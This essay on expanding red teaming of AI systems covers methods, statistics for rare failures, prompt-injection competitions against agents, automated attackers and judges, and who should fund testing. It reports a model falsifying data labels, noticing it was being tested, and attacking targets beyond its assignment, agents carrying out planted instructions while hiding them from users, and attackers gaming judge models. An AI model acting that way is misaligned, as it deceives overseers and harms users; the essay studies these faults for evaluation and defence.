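# Expanding red teaming of AI systems, and the harms independent groups should test next

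## What red teaming is and who does it now

Red teaming an AI system means trying to make it behave in harmful or unintended ways, in order to find faults before users or attackers do. A tester might pose as a fraudster who wants help with a scam, or as a teenager who asks a chatbot for diet tips, and record the replies. By 2024 every major developer of AI models claimed to do some form of red teaming, according to *Red Teaming for GenAI Harms*, a discussion paper published that year by Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator. Outside firms, charities, universities, government bodies and members of the public also do it.

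People use the term "red teaming" loosely. The 2023 US executive order on AI defined it as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system", which could describe almost any test. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) applies it to any structured exploration of a new system's risks. Elsewhere, OpenAI uses it only for stress tests of specific safeguards. When specialists try out a model and fill in surveys about what it can do, OpenAI calls it "subject-matter expert probing" instead.

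Unlike a red-team exercise, a benchmark is a fixed set of questions that testers put to every model in the same form, usually with automatic marking. MLCommons released the trial version of a safety benchmark in April 2024, with more than 43,000 prompts in 13 categories of harm. Because the prompts stay the same, testers can compare scores between models. A red team writes new prompts as it learns what the system gets wrong, so it can find faults that nobody thought to test for in the benchmark. However, the results of two red-team exercises are rarely comparable.

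An audit checks whether a company tested what it promised to test, kept records and fixed what it found. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024), a critical survey from Carnegie Mellon University, cites an older warning from computer security that red teaming "is not an audit", and that people who treat it as one will share less about possible weaknesses. This is plausible, since staff who expect a pass or a fail have a reason to keep quiet.

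### One exercise from start to finish

Ofcom illustrates the steps with an invented case. A large social media service popular with children wants to add a chatbot that produces text and images, and decides to test it for eating disorder content.

To set the scope, the service has picked one harm category (a named type of damage that testers look for), and it agrees on a definition with examples of what falls inside and outside it. It could instead have told testers to look for anything harmful. Feffer and colleagues describe a trade-off. Narrow instructions can cause testers to miss problems that the organisers did not foresee, while vague ones may yield findings that have little to do with how people use the product.

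The next step is to choose a threat model, which CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, defines as a description of the AI system, its relevant vulnerabilities and the contexts in which they might arise, including the people involved. For the chatbot, one threat model might involve a child asking for health tips in good faith, and another might involve a user deliberately trying to get the harmful content. These require different tests and different definitions of failure. CSET compares the choice to a bank hiring people to test its vault, where a team equipped with lockpicks will learn little about whether a smooth talker could persuade an employee to open the door. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) summarises the threat model as a question: "risks of what, to whom, posed by whom or what?"

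Red teams can include specialists in the harms being tested. In a hypothetical example from Ofcom, a service recruits its own employees and an outside specialist in child safety and eating disorders. In a real exercise, the testing firm ActiveFence used researchers in child safety, suicide, hate speech and other fields. They wrote over 20,000 prompts in seven languages, and native speakers supplied or translated the wording.

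The testers then make their attempts, either writing every prompt by hand or using automated red teaming, in which one AI model writes the attacks and often another grades the replies. The interface they use affects what they find. Ahmad and colleagues note that a programming interface (API) lets testers run many attempts by script, while the consumer product more closely reflects what a user would encounter.

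Grading usually produces an attack success rate, the share of attempts or test sessions in which testers obtained the harmful behaviour. Readers need to know which unit was used, because a system that fails in 2% of single attempts may fail far more often when the attacker gets fifteen tries. Some graders use finer scales than safe or unsafe. ActiveFence, for example, has separately recorded cases where a model gave a harmless reply only because it did not recognise a dangerous request, since a more capable version might recognise it and comply. Judge models, which are AI models that decide whether a reply counts as harmful, now do much of the grading. CSET looked at 18 tools that can run tests directly against a model and found that over half used AI graders, none explicitly provided for human grading, and their documentation did not discuss how reliable the AI grades were.

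The testers write a report, typically with each prompt and reply, the category of harm, a severity rating and the reasons for it. The company is responsible for fixing the problems, and can retrain the model, filter its inputs or outputs, or delay the release. Experts told Ofcom that firms find this step difficult and sometimes skip it because they are eager to launch. One said that a firm is less likely to act on a fault that took more than 20 exchanges to appear, because ordinary users seldom go that far. That is a poor reason to ignore harms that grow over a long conversation.

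The last step is retesting. For its image generator DALL-E 3, OpenAI took prompts from human red teamers, had a language model produce more like them, and turned the collection into an automatic check. In 2026 it similarly tested GPT-6 Astra, its most capable broadly released model, with jailbreaks (prompts meant to get round a model's refusals) from earlier rounds of testing. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Reusing prompts this way turns the red team's work into a benchmark, and a model can do well on old attacks but still fail on new ones. To guard partly against this, OpenAI ran another set of jailbreak tests on Astra in which half the prompts came from an attacker model that had supplied none of the training data.

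### Who tests, and what they can see

In first-party testing, a company tests a system it built. A contracted evaluator is an outside person or firm that tests under an agreement with the company, which sets the scope. An independent group is a non-profit, academic lab or public body that chooses its own questions and can publish without the company's approval. Members of the public also take part as paid crowdworkers, event visitors, competition entrants or bounty hunters.

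| Tester | Example | What they usually see |
|---|---|---|
| Company staff | OpenAI's internal red team | Unreleased versions, with and without safeguards, and the model's internals |
| Contracted evaluators | Gray Swan, ActiveFence | A version the company chooses, mostly through an API, sometimes with safeguards off |
| Government institutes | UK AI Security Institute (AISI) | Often an unreleased version, by arrangement with the company |
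| Independent non-profits | Center for Countering Digital Hate | The public product, as any customer sees it |
| Academic labs | University research groups | Public products, and the full internals of openly published models |
| The public | Crowdworkers, conference visitors | A test interface, for a short session |

The stage at which testers get in matters as much as the depth of access. Ahmad and colleagues point out that an early version without safeguards can reveal a model's raw abilities, but the findings may be obsolete by launch. The released product has everything in place, including the monitoring and enforcement that earlier versions lack. By then, though, users already have it. Independent groups mostly have to work at this late stage. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, for instance, tested six popular chatbots on its own initiative. (Embedded assessors, outside evaluators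 who work inside a company for a period, get access to some internal systems and staff.)

How developers respond to independent findings is also less certain. Feffer and colleagues describe researchers who told OpenAI that they could make ChatGPT reveal its training data, and published 90 days later. OpenAI then made the attack less likely to succeed and changed its terms of use to forbid it. Feffer and colleagues treat this as a rare case of a visible response; most of the faults that outside researchers had reported persisted.

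### Historical background

Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, trace the name to war games. In 1812 the Prussian army adopted a tabletop game in which blue pieces stood for its own forces and red for the enemy. American planners used the same colours in Cold War simulations, with red for the Soviet Union, and in the 1980s the National Security Agency began using red teams to assess the security of classified systems. Military red teams also challenged a plan's assumptions before anyone acted on it. Majumdar and colleagues complain that AI companies still attack their systems but have dropped much of this questioning, because they mostly test things they have already built.

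*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, published by Anthropic in 2022, was an early large study of red teaming for language models. Over eight months, 324 crowdworkers, paid $15 to $20 an hour, made 38,961 attacks on models of three sizes and four types. Anthropic published all the attacks. Larger models were harder to attack if they had been trained on human ratings of their replies, but size made little difference for the other types. The attackers rated their own success, so the results depend on their judgement of what counted as harm. Feffer and colleagues note that some attackers repeatedly went after the same kind of harm because it was easy to produce.

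In 2023 the hacker conference DEF CON hosted what Majumdar and colleagues call the largest AI red teaming exercise up to that time. Visitors tested models from several developers, and each visitor completed a single task. Feffer and colleagues put the time per task in crowdsourced exercises like this at about 30 to 50 minutes. That is enough time to find quick, obvious failures, but not a harm that takes an hour of conversation to develop.

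Company exercises from the same period used fewer people, and each person spent longer testing. Ofcom reports that 50 experts, paid roughly $100 an hour, tested GPT-4 for 10 to 40 hours each, or 500 to 2,000 hours in total. Meta used 350 people to test Llama 2, about 20 of them on an internal team.

### Outside testers in the system cards of 2026

A system card is a document that a company publishes with a model to describe its tests and their results. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on 3 September and revised several times that month, details work by three outside organisations.

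Apollo Research, which tests models for deception and sabotage, had three days to test Astra. For two of those days, it had high-volume access to a version whose written reasoning it could read. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But in 41.1% of samples at one setting and 50.6% at a higher one, Astra's reasoning mentioned that it was being tested. Because of this and the short testing period, Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way.

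AISI built a new test for agents, which are AI systems that use tools over many steps with little human direction. It gave Astra difficult cybersecurity tasks in a simulated setting and checked whether it attacked targets outside the assignment. Astra did so in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. The institute warned that it had tested only a narrow range of behaviours and that a model may act differently outside a simulation.

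Gray Swan, an adversarial testing firm, ran 1,810 attacks from its early 2026 competitions. Each attack hid instructions in material that an agent reads. Gray Swan estimated an 8.5% chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed against Astra, and a 27.0% chance against GPT-5.6 Sol.

OpenAI measures outside effort in days for Apollo, in simulated runs for AISI and in attacks for Gray Swan. None of the three accounts includes the number of people involved or the hours they worked, so a funder cannot compare them with the GPT-4 figures or use them to estimate the cost of a similar exercise. The outside tests also covered fairly similar subjects: deception, sabotage, and agents that exceed their instructions or follow someone else's. For mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm, the card includes results from OpenAI's own simulated conversations.

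Comparing companies is harder still. Anthropic reports internal and external red teaming of the cyber safeguards on Claude Fable 5, its June 2026 model, but the companies have not settled on a common measure. When VentureBeat compared the system cards for two 2025 models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5, it found that Anthropic relied on success rates over campaigns of 200 attempts, while OpenAI reported resistance to attempted jailbreaks in a different form.

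### The charge of "security theater"

Feffer and colleagues argue that red teaming comes close to security theatre, a measure that reassures people more than it protects them, when companies and regulators offer it as the answer to every AI risk. They examined 104 research papers and six red-teaming exercises, including Anthropic's 2022 study, the GPT-4 tests and DEF CON. Aims were often as broad as finding "harmful" behaviour. Only three of the six exercises led to published examples of what testers found, none had its full cost reported, and none led to a decision to withhold the model. Of the papers, 69 dealt only with risks whose seriousness people dispute, such as offensive text, and 19 dealt only with problems that nearly everyone would call a fault, such as leaking private information.

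The same survey also provides evidence in favour of red teaming, which in all six cases exposed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to miss. These cases can't be used to estimate a success rate, because the survey drew on public reports and news stories, and a company has little reason to publicise an exercise that found nothing. They are still evidence against relying on benchmarks alone. For example, Ahmad and colleagues report that red teamers found the voice version of GPT-4o would sometimes imitate the voice of the person speaking to it, and that OpenAI used the red teamers' data to build a safeguard and an automatic test for that fault.

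The charge is therefore stronger against what companies do with the results than against the testing itself. Majumdar and colleagues, who want more red teaming, say that without a process for tracking and fixing faults the work becomes a performance. Ahmad and colleagues, writing for OpenAI, concede that red teaming needs thresholds set by outsiders and some accountability for what testers find. Some red teaming has become less vague since 2024. AISI's test of Astra, for example, defined the behaviour, stated the setting and counted the failures.

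Feffer and colleagues ask that any report on a red-teaming exercise cover the resources used, whether the exercise met goals set beforehand, the fixes that followed, and the other tests the system went through. OpenAI's accounts of its three outside testers cover the results well but the resources poorly, and anyone planning a similar exercise would need the information about resources first.

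## How much testing is enough, and how much of it machines can do

The amount of testing a system needs depends first on how rare a failure the testers want to catch. Suppose a chatbot gives a harmful reply in a fraction p of conversations, and testers read n conversations picked at random from ordinary use. Each conversation has a chance of 1 − p of going well. If the conversations are independent, all n go well with a chance of (1 − p)^n, so the testers see at least one failure with a chance of

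1 − (1 − p)^n

If a failure happens once in 1,000 conversations, testers who read 100 conversations have just under a 10% chance of seeing it. The chance rises to 63% if they read 1,000 and 95% if they read 3,000.

The same formula lets testers estimate an upper limit on the failure rate when they see no failures in n conversations. The limit is the rate p at which there would be only a 5% chance of seeing no failures. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If there are no failures in n random trials, the rate is below about 3/n, with 95% confidence.

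Testers would need about 3 million random conversations to have a 95% chance of seeing a failure that happens once in a million conversations. On a hypothetical service with 1.2 billion weekly users who each have one conversation a week, that failure would happen about 1,200 times a week. Human testing is far smaller in scale. The 50 experts who tested GPT-4 worked at most 40 hours each, so at ten conversations an hour they could have held 20,000. If those had been a random sample with no failures, the testers could have used the rule of three to conclude with 95% confidence that the failure rate was below about 1 in 6,700. That would still allow up to 180,000 failures a week on the hypothetical service.

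These figures also hold only if the graders catch every failure. If they miss half, the testers need twice as many conversations. The result applies only to the version of the system they tested and the kinds of use they sampled.

### Searching instead of sampling

Red teams usually start where they expect trouble and adapt as they go, rather than sampling at random. Suppose a failure that happens in one in a million conversations overall happens in one in 50 when a user raises a certain topic in a certain way. A tester who guesses the topic and the wording needs about 150 attempts, instead of 3 million, for a 95% chance of seeing the failure at least once.

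Attacks can succeed far more often when they adapt to the target's replies. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), a fixed attack against an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini never succeeded. An automated search that learned from each reply succeeded in 75% of the test cases, and those successes took a median of 58 queries.

However, success rates from a search do not estimate harm in ordinary use. That harm depends on how often people send each kind of message and how often the system fails in response. Testers choose their own messages, so their results do not show how common those messages are. A system that fails in 30% of a red team's attempts could fail every hour in public use or almost never. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) points out that an optimised search can find failures too rare to ever come up in practice. Such a search can also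 miss common failures if it tries the wrong kinds of message.

Searching for failures reflects real conditions more closely when the threat is a deliberate attacker, because fraudsters and hackers search for them too. Even then, the failure rate depends on the testers' skill, their persistence and what they knew about the system.

### Two public competitions

Gray Swan, which later tested GPT-6 Astra, ran two large public competitions in which people attacked AI agents. Both involved prompt injection, in which an attacker writes text that gets an agent to break its rules. The attacker can type the text into the chat (direct injection) or plant it in an email, web page or file that the agent will read (indirect injection).

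*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports on the first, which ran from 8 March to 6 April 2025. The UK AI Security Institute sponsored it with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other developers. Participants did not know which model they were attacking. In one of the 44 simulated scenarios, the agent was a medical clerk with access to 100 patients' records, and participants had to make it reveal another patient's records. AI systems judged the attempts, and human experts ruled on appeals.

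*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the second, which allowed only indirect attacks. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent carried out the harmful action and its final reply gave the user no sign of it. A program checked the action, and a judge model checked the reply.

| | 2025 competition | Competition reported in 2026 |
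|---|---|---|
| Length | About a month | Three weeks |
| Participants | Almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Attempts | About 1.8 million | 271,588 |
| Successes | Over 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Successes per 100 attempts | About 3.4 | About 3.2 |
| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Scenarios | 44 | 41 |
| Prize money | $171,800 | $40,000 |

The two success rates per attempt are close, but this means little because the models and tasks differed and the second competition defined success more strictly. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* reports a much higher headline rate, 12.7%, because it measures success per session, and a participant could make many attempts in each one. Indirect attacks succeeded in 27.1% of sessions and direct ones in 5.7%.

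In the second competition, the success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants still succeeded at least once against Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the final results, and against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. A company choosing an agent would want both numbers, because someone who saw only the 0.5% might think Opus 4.5 was close to safe.

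Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound on vulnerability to single-turn attacks, not real-world attack frequencies, because participants could read the agent's conversation before writing the attack and knew exactly which action they had to trigger. Real attackers would usually have to find this out for themselves. However, "upper bound" seems a little too strong, because a more skilled group might have done better under the same rules.

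The prize money came to roughly 10 cents per attempt in the first competition and 15 cents in the second, or about $2.80 and $4.60 per successful attempt. These figures exclude the costs of the platform, model use and staff, as well as the unpaid time of participants who won nothing.

### What happens when attackers try again

The formula for random sampling also applies to one attacker who keeps trying. If each attempt has a 1% chance of succeeding, 100 attempts have a 63% chance of producing at least one success.

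After the 2025 competition, the organisers picked 4,700 successful attacks and ran them against 19 models. With one query per target behaviour, the models broke their rules for 20% to 60% of the behaviours, and most were close to 100% after ten queries. These attacks had all worked on some model already, so the results apply to an attacker with a good collection of proven attacks, and a beginner would do worse.

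Persistence also helped people who started from nothing. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users of Crucible, a website where people try to extract secrets from AI systems or get round their restrictions. Only 2% of attempts succeeded, but users eventually solved 49% of the challenges they took on.

The formula converts a single-try success rate into a many-try rate correctly only if every attempt has the same chance of success. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) put 100 harmful requests to older Llama 2 models under 49 different settings and collected 49 replies to each request under each setting. The average success rate for a single reply stayed near 20% under most settings, but the share of requests that succeeded at least once in 49 tries rose considerably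 under some of them. This happened because more requests had a small chance of success instead of practically none. A request with a 1% chance of success per try has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries. Testers who want to know what a persistent attacker could do therefore have to repeat the requests.

Testers also have to state the number of tries. Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined a published comparison in which one attack method scored 89% and another 31%. The first score came from picking the most promising of 392 replies to each request, and the second from a single reply. In their own test, they sent each request 50 times to one Llama 2 model, with no special technique, and succeeded for 83% of the requests. The best specialised method in an earlier study had scored 88% on the same model, though with a different judge.

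Repeating attacks also matters after a fix. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same models, many did not work a second time. If an attack works half the time, one failed rerun is weak evidence of a fix, but five failed reruns in a row would happen by chance only about 3% of the time if the fault remained.

### Forecasting failures that a test is too small to show

Jones and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic, looked for a way to predict rare failures from a small test. Their method relies on variation in a model's replies to the same prompt. A prompt that gets a refusal on the first try may get a harmful answer on the two-hundredth. They define a prompt's elicitation probability as the share of replies that show the unwanted behaviour. A test that records one reply to each of 1,000 prompts might find only refusals, but measuring elicitation probabilities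 can show which prompts were most likely to get a harmful answer.

The tester measures the elicitation probability, q, for each of several hundred prompts and keeps the ten highest values. The researchers found that −ln(−ln q) for the worst prompts rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of prompts. The tester therefore fits a line to the top ten and extends it to the number of prompts expected after release.

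Suppose, using invented numbers, that the worst 1 in 100 prompts have an elicitation probability of at least 0.01%, and the worst 1 in 1,000 have at least 0.1%. Then −ln q falls from 9.2 to 6.9, so it is multiplied by 0.75. If the line holds, each further tenfold increase in prompts multiplies it by 0.75 as well. The forecast is then about 0.6% for the worst 1 in 10,000 and about 2% for the worst 1 in 100,000. A tester who sent 1,000 prompts would thus have predicted that someone sending 100,000 would find a prompt that works about once in 50 tries.

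The researchers checked the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the elicitation probability of the worst prompt among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method. Forecasts that are too low are dangerous because they give a developer false confidence. A margin of a factor of ten in either direction is too wide for a company to certify a product as safe, but the forecasts could help it decide whether to delay a release for more testing.

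Researchers have checked the method only on deployments up to 1,000 times larger than the test. It also assumes that future prompts will resemble the test prompts, which would not hold if attackers changed their approach. In most of the experiments, the researchers read the probability of a particular answer directly from the model, which takes little computation. When they had to collect actual replies, they sampled at least 100 for each of 10,000 prompts, or at least a million in total. An outside group that can use only the public product would probably have to collect replies too, which takes more computation.

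### More attempts or more kinds of test

In the second competition, the number of successes against every model rose roughly in line with the number of attempts, without leveling off. This seems to contradict the expectation that, once a funder has paid for 100,000 attempts on a model, another 100,000 would turn up mostly known faults.

But part of the steady rise in successes came from people finding the same weakness again. The organisers removed only exact duplicates. They also selected some of the successful attacks for a benchmark and grouped them by similarity. The largest group contained 63 attacks with nearly the same wording, which together had worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. For some models, the count climbed faster once someone had found an attack that others could reuse. The total of 8,648 successes is therefore a poor guide to how many separate faults a developer has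 to fix.

Other results fit diminishing returns better. Once participants had succeeded in every scenario against Gemini 2.5 Pro, further attempts could not increase the number of scenarios broken. On Crucible, more than a quarter of all attempts went into a single challenge, and only 14 of the 311 people who tried it solved it. The automated search in *The Attacker Moves Second* could make up to 800 queries per case, but it mostly stopped improving after 100 to 200. The researchers suspect several separate searches would do better than one long one.

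More attempts may still be worthwhile when a system resists most attacks. Opus 4.5 faced about 12,000 attempts, and none succeeded in 24 of the scenarios, but that was only roughly 320 attempts per scenario, which is not many for a determined attacker. Successful attacks on a strong model are also more informative. Attacks that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on the other models, whereas none of the attacks that had worked on Alibaba's Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus 4.5.

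Adding people helps only if they are active or bring something new. The 50 most active participants in the second competition accounted for about 88% of the activity, so doubling the sign-ups would probably not have doubled the work. Only 1,550 attacks used another language or switched between languages. Both competitions tested whether agents broke stated rules, and neither could have found a harm that takes months of use to develop. A hundred more entrants of the same kind would not have filled these gaps, but ten nurses or ten Swahili speakers with tasks of their own might have started to.

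Once the faults found in one target start to repeat, money is probably better spent on testing a new harm, language or setting. This is an inference from the counts, since neither competition was designed to compare broader testing with more testing of the same target.

No amount of red teaming can show that a fault is absent. Chouldechova and colleagues describe much of it as a kind of "existence proof", in which one harmful reply proves that the system can produce it. The rule of three applies to random samples, so it puts no limit on what a cleverer attacker could find. A tester who stopped after the fixed attack on GPT-5 Mini would have reported a success rate of zero. Testers who find nothing should therefore report who looked, for how long and with what methods, so that readers can judge how thorough the search was.

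### How automated red teaming works

The main objection to hiring more testers is that machines can now do the work. In a typical automated set-up, a person writes a goal, such as getting a customer service agent to reveal another customer's address. An attacking model writes a prompt, and the system under test (the target) replies. A judge model scores the reply, and the attacking model uses the score to write its next prompt. The loop continues until an attempt succeeds or the budget runs out.

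The cost of each attempt is therefore the price of one call to each of the three models, plus a share of the cost of setting up the test and checking the results. Long conversations need more calls. Better attacking models also cost more, so the choice of attacker matters. Jones and colleagues considered cases in which one attacker cost 10 to 100 times as much as another, and used their forecasts to choose which would find the worse failure on a fixed budget. They chose correctly 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always choosing the attacker that won more often.

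Automated systems can run attacks quickly, but people still have to establish which findings are real. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) reports that one system ran 7,727 trials against Meta's Llama Scout in about three hours, with an attack success rate of about 85%. The system's developers ran this test themselves, against a single model. The software labelled 232 of the findings as critical. Reviewing these would take a specialist 19 hours at five minutes each, over six times as long as the test.

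That step is hard to skip, especially when failures are rare. Suppose a system fails in 1 of every 1,000 replies, and a judge model catches 90% of the failures but also wrongly flags 1% of the harmless replies. In 100,000 replies, it would flag 90 failures and 999 harmless replies, so about 92% of its flags would be wrong. Such errors can also distort comparisons between systems. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems that both truly fail half the time. A judge that is 80% accurate on each could put their average failure rates at 46% and 60%, because it makes different kinds of mistakes on them.

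An attacking model can also learn to get high scores from the judge without achieving what the researchers wanted, as one of the trained attackers did in *The Attacker Moves Second*. The researchers recommend reading the attacks as well as the scores. The same caution would apply if AI models sorted through the records of a real incident.

Specialised harms make the problem worse. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) describes an attacking model built to pursue goals it was not trained on. The researchers say they would have preferred human grading, but judging some of the new goals needed specialist knowledge, so they relied on automatic checks. They also did not train or test the attacker specifically in languages other than English. The way people brief automated attackers may narrow their testing further. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*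 (2026) reports that instructions for these systems tend to be about harm in general, while those for human testers are more often about a particular field.

### People and machines compared

In the largest comparison, which used data from Crucible, Mulla and colleagues found that users who automated at least some of their attempts at a challenge solved it 69.5% of the time, compared with 47.6% for those who worked only by hand. But when people solved a challenge by hand, they were about five times faster.

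This is weaker evidence for automated testing than it looks. Automated sessions averaged 472.5 attempts and manual ones 8, so the comparison partly reflects who kept going and who gave up. Users also chose their own method. Someone who can write a program to attack a model is probably more skilled than the average visitor, and has little reason to write one for an easy challenge. The researchers acknowledge that the choice of challenges biases the results. They work for Dreadnode, the company that runs Crucible. The challenges are also puzzles in which success usually means finding a hidden piece of text, so a computer can check the answer without judging harm.

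*The Attacker Moves Second* contains a better-matched comparison, in which people and an automated search attacked the same 29 combinations of task, model and defence. At least one person succeeded in every case, while the search succeeded in 69%. But the human figure combines many participants' attempts, and the search ran only once on each case. Only three people attempted all 29. The best succeeded in 75%, about two cases more than the search, and the other two did worse than the search. This suggests that in 2025 the search was about as good as a strong individual and clearly worse than a crowd. The search used Gemini 2.5 Pro to write its attacks, and a newer model might narrow the gap.

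People and machines also seem to find different attacks. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (2025) notes that human testers often miss strange-looking inputs that algorithms with access to a model's internals find. But people have also discovered some strategies that automated systems did not, and those strategies worked on many models once they were known.

If so, combining the two should help, and there is some evidence that it does. *AutoRedTeamer* (2025) describes an automated system that can use attacks devised by people, attacks it has devised itself, or both. It succeeded 75% of the time with the human attacks and 78% with its own. With both, the paper gives 82% in one place and 86% in another, a modest gain either way. On Crucible, by contrast, users who mixed manual and automated sessions solved 63.1% of their challenges, while those who only automated solved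 76.9%. Mulla and colleagues nevertheless recommend a mixture. These success rates do not support that recommendation, but it may still be right, since the mixed group would include people who turned to automation after getting stuck working by hand.

For a programme run outside the AI companies, the bigger difference is that an automated attacker needs a written goal and a judge that can recognise success before it starts. Automated attackers therefore suit known faults, where testers want to know how many variations of an attack still work after a fix, much better than poorly understood harms, for which nobody can yet write the goal or check the judge. For example, human red teamers recognised that GPT-4o was imitating a user's voice when they heard it, and OpenAI built an automatic test for the problem afterwards.

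## Who should test, and who should pay

Company staff, contracted evaluators, academic labs, non-profits and government institutes can all set the goals of a test and judge its results, but they differ in what they can see, what they may ask and what they may publish.

| Group | Knowledge of the system | Choice of questions | Freedom to publish | Computing budget | Speed | Dangerous information |
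|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | Fullest | Follows company priorities | Company decides | Largest | Can test throughout development | Already hold it |
| Contracted evaluators | What the company shows them | Within an agreed scope | Depends on the contract | Often supplied by the company | Often a few days before release | Handled under the company's rules |
| Academic labs | Public products, full internals of open models | Free | Free | Small | Slow | Few can store it securely |
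| Non-profits | Public products; a few see internal models | Free, unless they need company access | Free, except for confidential evidence | Small, sometimes with free company credit | Fast on public products | Varies widely |
| Government institutes | Often unreleased models, by arrangement | Free within their remit | Limited by secrecy and agreements | Depends on the state | Depends on when access starts | Can use staff with security clearance |

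Some groups fit in two rows. Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, picks its own research questions and takes no payment for evaluating company models. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes how it got access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for a public report on risk. METR wrote that the companies had no editorial control over the risk report but could decide which non-public evidence it disclosed. METR could therefore reach its own conclusions but could not always show readers the evidence for them.

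That limit mattered more in a later project. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks studying how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, and concluded in November 2026 that progress, measured by test scores, was very roughly twice as fast as in previous years. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), Anthropic redacted the most important evidence. Outsiders therefore had little means of checking the published conclusion.

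Contracted evaluators often have too little time. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests what models can do in biology, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to test GPT-6 Astra before release but got four. SecureBio also reduced the scope of its assessment. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* points out that, according to AEF-1, a voluntary standard for evaluators' working conditions, an independent evaluation often needs 20 business days or more. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, another testing group, told NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice of a release.

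Government institutes have an advantage when a test involves secrets. A June 2026 executive order directed US agencies to develop a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to a new model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman, wants to make such reviews compulsory. He argues that outside testing organisations lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews. His argument is a good one for tests of whether a model could help someone build a weapon, because the testers may need classified knowledge to judge the answers. It has little bearing on tests for harms such as fraud or eating disorders, because a clearance doesn't help testers there.

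Academic labs do best at slow work that does not depend on a company's goodwill, such as developing ways to measure harm, checking other people's claims and taking openly published models apart. Feffer and colleagues, for instance, needed no developer's permission for their survey. Universities also employ doctors, lawyers and linguists whom a small testing firm could not afford to keep on staff. But peer review can take so long that a company has replaced the model by the time the paper appears. Chouldechova and colleagues' 2026 paper uses Llama 2 models, which date from 2023. The delay does not weaken their point about measurement, but it would be a serious problem for someone deciding whether a current product is safe. API charges also limit the size of experiments. At a hypothetical price of one cent per reply, the million replies that Jones and colleagues needed for a forecast would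 cost $10,000, not counting grading. A one-year grant may pay for one round of tests, but not for retesting every new version or following the same users for several years. Grants are also competitive. The AI Safety Fund, which AI companies and philanthropists set up in 2023, chose one group of projects from over 100 proposals, according to a notice copied on Longterm Wiki. The winners included the universities of Illinois and Toronto.

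### The company case for testing in-house

Companies can argue that their own staff have more context, because they know how they trained the model, which faults earlier versions had and how customers use it. They can also use data they would never hand over. Shortly after METR's report on Anthropic, OpenAI published its own study of how much AI was speeding up its research. The study found only a small increase in the rate of progress on a similar measure, and Mother Jones judged that it contained richer data. A company's report can therefore be more informative than an outside report that the company has redacted, although OpenAI also chose what to include.

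Security is a second reason to limit outside access. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in METR's report, saying the details were commercially sensitive and risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". In the same statement, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. Outside groups are also targets for attackers. METR's *Updates* report that attackers stole one of its API keys for public models in 2026 and later probed its publicly accessible systems. METR believes they reached no sensitive information either time.

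In-house testers can also test a new version the day it is built, while an outside group may first have to negotiate a contract, set up secure accounts and learn how the system works.

Outsiders with good access have found faults that insiders had missed. In March 2026 METR reported that one of its employees had spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents, and had discovered several new vulnerabilities. In October it reported that one METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, had spent three weeks doing similar work at OpenAI and had also found new vulnerabilities. These are METR's own accounts of its work, but they make it hard to argue that outsiders need years inside a company to be useful.

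Outside testers also depend on staff who feel free to talk to them. In October 2026 OpenAI fired three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. CNBC (2026) reported that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they had been fired over how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak to third parties. Such fear would make any outside assessment worse, whatever the reason for the firings.

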